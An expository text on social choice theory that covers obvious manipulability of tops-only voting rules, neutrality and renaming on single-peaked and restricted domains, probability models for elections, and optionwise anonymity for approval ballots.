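A tops-only rule that passes this weaker test, by never causing regret, must be strategy-proof. If a voter with top *t* can gain by lying when *w* wins, so can a voter with the same top who ranks *w* last. No other ballot could have given the second voter a worse result than *w*, so that voter regrets telling the truth. On the universal domain, with three or more alternatives that can all win, only dictatorships therefore pass.

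The weaker condition allows new rules, but none that are tops-only. For example, the maxmin rule uses lower choices by electing the alternative whose lowest position on any ballot is highest. If a fixed voter's ranking breaks ties, this rule never causes regret, and it is neutral but not anonymous.

### Obvious manipulation

A different approach does distinguish between tops-only rules. It assumes that voters know which outcomes are possible under each ballot they could cast, but know nothing about the other ballots. A false ballot that is profitable in at least one case is an obvious manipulation if its best possible outcome is better for the voter than the true ballot's best, or if its worst possible outcome is better than the true ballot's worst. Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill introduced this idea in 2020, and *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (Aziz and Lam, 2021) applied it to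 voting.

Aziz and Lam show that plurality is not obviously manipulable if there are at least three voters and three alternatives. Whatever one voter does, the others can elect any alternative by all voting for it, so every ballot has the same best and worst possible outcomes. A voter who ranks the alternatives *cba* in Fishburn's profile can gain by voting for *b*, but would need information about the other votes to know this.

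Arribillaga and Bonifacio found that when every alternative can win under a tops-only rule on the universal domain, the rule has no obvious manipulations if and only if every veto is strong. A voter can veto *x* if one of their ballots makes it impossible for *x* to win. The veto is strong if every ballot that ranks another alternative first does this.

Suppose a veto is not strong. In the main case, a vote for *z* rules out *x*, but a vote for *y* does not. A voter who ranks *y* first and *x* last then has an obvious manipulation, because voting truthfully for *y* leaves *x* possible, while voting for *z* rules it out. The argument again works by fixing the voter's first choice and choosing the rest of the ranking so that the manipulation exists.

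For the converse, suppose every veto is strong. The possible winners are then the alternative a voter names and all those the voter cannot veto. Telling the truth makes the voter's favourite a possible winner, so no lie has a better best case. A lie can only remove the favourite from the possible winners or add a less preferred alternative, so no lie has a better worst case either.

Rules that all fail ordinary strategy-proofness on the universal domain can fare very differently on this test. Of the 28 median rules for three voters on a scale from 1 to 7, only four have no obvious manipulations, because Arribillaga and Bonifacio's condition requires the lower fixed point to be 1 or 2 and the higher one to be 6 or 7. If both fixed points are at 1, the lowest top wins, and a voter who ranks 7 first and 5 last can rule out 5 by voting for 4. Such a ranking is not single-peaked, which is why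 the problem does not arise on the domain for which Moulin designed these rules.

Suppose a group of *n* voters chooses a set of objects by adopting each one that enough voters want. The number required must be between 2 and *n* − 1, or a single voter could force or block the adoption of an object.

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* extends the method to groups of voters who coordinate their ballots. The possible outcomes depend only on the first choices the group reports, while the members' true lower rankings can be anything.

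Passing the test is weak evidence that a rule is good. Under the status-quo rule, each ballot leaves only two outcomes possible, the alternative it names and the status quo, so every veto is strong and the rule passes. But no single ballot can rule out the status quo, so the status quo can win even when every voter ranks it last.

### When the winner is Pareto-dominated

An alternative with at least one first place is never Pareto-dominated. If an alternative has no first places, the counts are not enough to determine whether it is dominated. When such an alternative wins, the same first choices can come from voters who all regard it as a good compromise or from voters who all dislike it.

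*A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026) studies a family of rules for which this matters. The alternatives are the points of a tree, and each rule fixes one of the tree's end points in advance. The rule takes the smallest connected part of the tree that contains all the voters' tops and elects the alternative in that part closest to the fixed end point. Each of these rules is anonymous, unanimous and tops-only.

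Suppose *d* is at the centre of a tree with three arms that end at *a*, *b* and *c*, and the fixed end point is *c*. If there are two voters, one with top *a* and the other with top *b*, the connected part is *a*–*d*–*b*, so *d* wins.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Position of *d* |
|---|---|---|
| *adbc* | *bdac* | second for both, and nothing dominates it |
| *abcd* | *bacd* | last for both, and every other alternative dominates it |

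The rankings in the first row are single-peaked on the tree, because any path from a voter's top reaches *d* before any other end point. Bhattacharya and Pramanik note that these rules are always efficient on such a domain. They also prove that, if every alternative is the top of some permitted ranking, the rules for a given tree are all strategy-proof if and only if the domain is single-peaked on that tree. In the second row, voter 1 can gain by voting for *b*, which then wins unanimously.

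If the tree is a line, the winner is always some voter's top, so the rule is efficient on every domain, but each of these rules is inefficient on the universal domain when the tree has branches. A proof of efficiency therefore has to take into account which rankings are permitted, and checking one convenient profile for each count vector is not enough.

### Renaming on a restricted domain

Restricting the rankings can also invalidate the renaming step, as the firehouse example showed. If *a*, *b* and *c* lie along a line in that order, only swapping *a* and *c*, which reverses the line, keeps every ballot single-peaked.

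With more alternatives, the share of usable renamings shrinks quickly. The calculations in *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (2015) use the fact that *m* alternatives have *m*!/2 orders along a line, counting an order and its reverse as one. Exactly two of the *m*! renamings therefore preserve any given line: the one that changes nothing and the reversal. For ten voters and four alternatives, the reversal reduces the 286 count vectors to 146 groups, whereas full neutrality would reduce them to 23.

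Applying the rule that alternatives with equal counts must win or lose together can produce a false theorem on the single-peaked domain, which is a more serious problem than a larger number of cases. Suppose three voters have the rankings *abc*, *bac* and *cba*, so that each alternative has one first place. On the universal domain, anonymity, neutrality and tops-onlyness require a three-way tie, so no resolute rule satisfies all three conditions. On the single-peaked domain, however, the ordinary median rule elects *b* alone.

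The median rule is anonymous and tops-only. With an odd number of voters it always elects the Condorcet winner, so it is also neutral under every renaming that turns one permitted profile into another. The impossibility proof would need to swap *a* and *b*, but that requires the ballot *cab*, which is not permitted. Swapping *a* and *c* is permitted, and *b* still wins.

Nehring and Puppe (2005), in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II*, examine what neutrality can mean on a wide class of such domains. They describe alternatives by yes-or-no properties and call a property together with its negation an issue. On a line, one issue is whether the alternative lies to the left or right of a given point. A voter prefers *y* to *z* if *y* has every property that *z* shares with the voter's favourite. If every alternative can win, a strategy-proof rule on these domains depends only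 on the voters' tops and decides each issue by a separate vote.

Neutrality then has two parts. A rule is neutral within issues if a property and its negation need the same support. It is neutral across issues if it treats different issues alike.

Suppose a firm has three applicants and must hire at least one. If three voters each want to hire a different applicant and nobody else, a majority vote on each applicant would reject all three, which isn't allowed. The firm can instead hire every applicant whom at least a third of the voters want. This rule is anonymous and strategy-proof, and it treats the applicants alike. It is not neutral within issues, because hiring an applicant takes only a third of the voters, while rejecting one takes more than two thirds.

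Renaming the applicants preserves this domain, but exchanging "hire" and "reject" does not, because it would turn "hire all three" into "hire nobody", which the domain excludes. Nehring and Puppe prove that full neutrality is possible without a dictator only if every three alternatives have a median, an alternative that lies between each pair of them. Here the three outcomes with a single hire have no median, since it would have to be "hire nobody". Anonymity is much less demanding. It is possible with any number of voters if one alternative has a median with every pair of other alternatives, as "hire all three" does.

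### After a proof has singled something out

Even on the universal domain, renaming may stop being valid partway through a proof. Many proofs use a pivotal voter, whose change of ballot changes the winner. Suppose five voters choose between *a* and *b* by majority. All start with *b* and switch to *a* one at a time, in numerical order. The winner changes when voter 3 switches, so voter 3 is pivotal.

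Anonymity lets us exchange voters 1 and 3 and call the pivotal voter "voter 1". But we must exchange them throughout the profile, so the voters who have already switched are now voters 2 and 3. If we then assume again that voters switch in numerical order, voter 1 switches first, while everyone else still supports *b*, and we wrongly conclude that *a* needs only one supporter to win.

The same care is needed when a proof has fixed a status quo. If there are three alternatives and *c* is the status quo, the only renaming still allowed is swapping *a* and *b*. For three voters, the number of cases grows as follows.

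| What the proof has singled out | Remaining cases |
|---|---|
| nothing | 3 |
| voter 1 | 4 |
| alternative *c* | 6 |
| voter 1 and alternative *c* | 10 |

Singling out voter 1 adds only one case, because the type (2, 1, 0) splits according to whether voter 1 shares a top with one other voter or the other two share a top. Singling out *c* adds more cases, because it matters whether *c* has two, one or no first places.

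### Equal cases are not equally likely

For three voters and three alternatives, the sorted types (3, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) cover 3, 18 and 6 of the 27 lists of tops, so an estimate of how often something happens cannot give each type a probability of one third.

Eğecioğlu and Giritligil compare three models commonly used for such estimates. Under impartial culture, every profile is equally likely. Under impartial anonymous culture, every tally of full rankings is equally likely. Their own model, impartial, anonymous and neutral culture, groups profiles that differ only by renaming voters, alternatives or both, and makes every group equally likely. The table adds two ways to assign equal weights.

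| What is equally likely | (3, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles (impartial culture) | 11.1% | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| Tallies (impartial anonymous culture) | 21.4% | 64.3% | 14.3% |
| Groups of tallies (with neutrality) | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Count vectors | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Sorted types | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The probability of a three-way plurality tie thus ranges from 10 to 33.3 per cent under the same voting rule. It also depends on whether one assigns equal weights before or after discarding the lower choices. A three-way tie is more likely with equal weights on tallies than with equal weights on count vectors.

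Under impartial culture, voters choose their rankings independently and uniformly at random, so with three alternatives two given voters have the same ranking with probability 1/6. Under impartial anonymous culture, every tally of rankings is equally likely, which makes agreement more common and raises the probability to 2/7. The anonymity of a voting rule is no reason to expect such agreement.

Eğecioğlu and Giritligil have a good reason to weight patterns equally in some studies. In earlier experiments, Murat Sertel and Giritligil showed people hypothetical electorates and asked which alternative should win. Drawing profiles at random would have shown them the common patterns repeatedly and might have missed the rare ones. But drawing each pattern with equal probability does not show how often it would occur in an election.

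Profiles that differ only by a renaming of the candidates need not be equally likely either. Xia notes that impartial culture has attracted much criticism but that no other model is widely accepted. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) uses the perturbed culture model, in which each voter has a fixed reference ranking with probability θ and a uniformly random ranking otherwise. If the reference ranking is *abc* and θ = 0.4, a voter ranks *a* first with probability 0.6, and *b* or *c* first with probability 0.2 each. With three voters, the counts (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) have the same sorted type, but the first has probability 0.216, nine times the second's 0.024.

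Renaming can still help if the claim concerns a whole family of distributions. Xia calls a family neutral if renaming the alternatives always turns one of its distributions into another. Perturbed culture has this property if any ranking may serve as the reference. For a claim about the worst distribution in the family, one can then assume without loss of generality that the reference ranking is *abc*, provided that the event does not depend on the alternatives' names. One cannot assume this when forecasting for an electorate known to favour *a*.

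On a restricted domain, even "every ballot is equally likely" favours some tops over others. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) describes two models for single-peaked votes. Walsh's model makes all single-peaked rankings equally likely, while Conitzer's draws the top at random first. With five alternatives on a line, the probabilities of the tops are:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
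| Walsh | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |
| Conitzer | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Under Walsh's model, the middle alternative is six times as likely to be a voter's first choice as either end, because six of the possible rankings put the middle first and only one puts a given end first. A simulation of plurality will therefore give quite different results under the two models.

### Approval ballots and a stronger anonymity

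With approval ballots, on which voters may approve any number of alternatives, anonymity alone does not reduce a profile to vote totals. An anonymous rule can still depend on which approvals appeared on the same ballot. For example, one variant of approval voting divides each voter's single vote equally among the alternatives they approve.

Consider five voters and two profiles with the same approval totals, 2 for *a* and 3 each for *b* and *c*.

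| Voter | Separate camps | Mixed approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | *a* and *b* |
| 2 | *a* | *a* and *c* |
| 3 | *b* and *c* | *b* and *c* |
| 4 | *b* and *c* | *b* |
| 5 | *b* and *c* | *c* |

Approval voting elects *b* and *c* in both profiles. The variant elects *a* with separate camps, as in the earlier example. With mixed approvals, *a* gets 1 vote and *b* and *c* get 2 each, so *b* and *c* tie. The variant is anonymous and neutral, but the approval totals do not determine its outcome.

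Exchanging whole ballots cannot turn one of these profiles into the other. To do that, we must move approvals of *b* between voters while leaving the approvals of *a* in place, then do the same for *c*. Goodin and List's stronger condition, optionwise anonymity, requires that such moves never change the outcome. With five voters and three alternatives, there are 32,768 approval profiles. Ordinary anonymity reduces them to 792 tallies of ballots, and optionwise anonymity reduces them to 216 lists of totals.

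Goodin and List connect the stronger condition to Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn's slogan "one candidate, one vote". On this view, an approval is a separate judgment about one candidate, so the voter's other approvals should not affect its weight. Someone who thinks every voter should have the same total weight to distribute can reject the condition and still accept ordinary anonymity.
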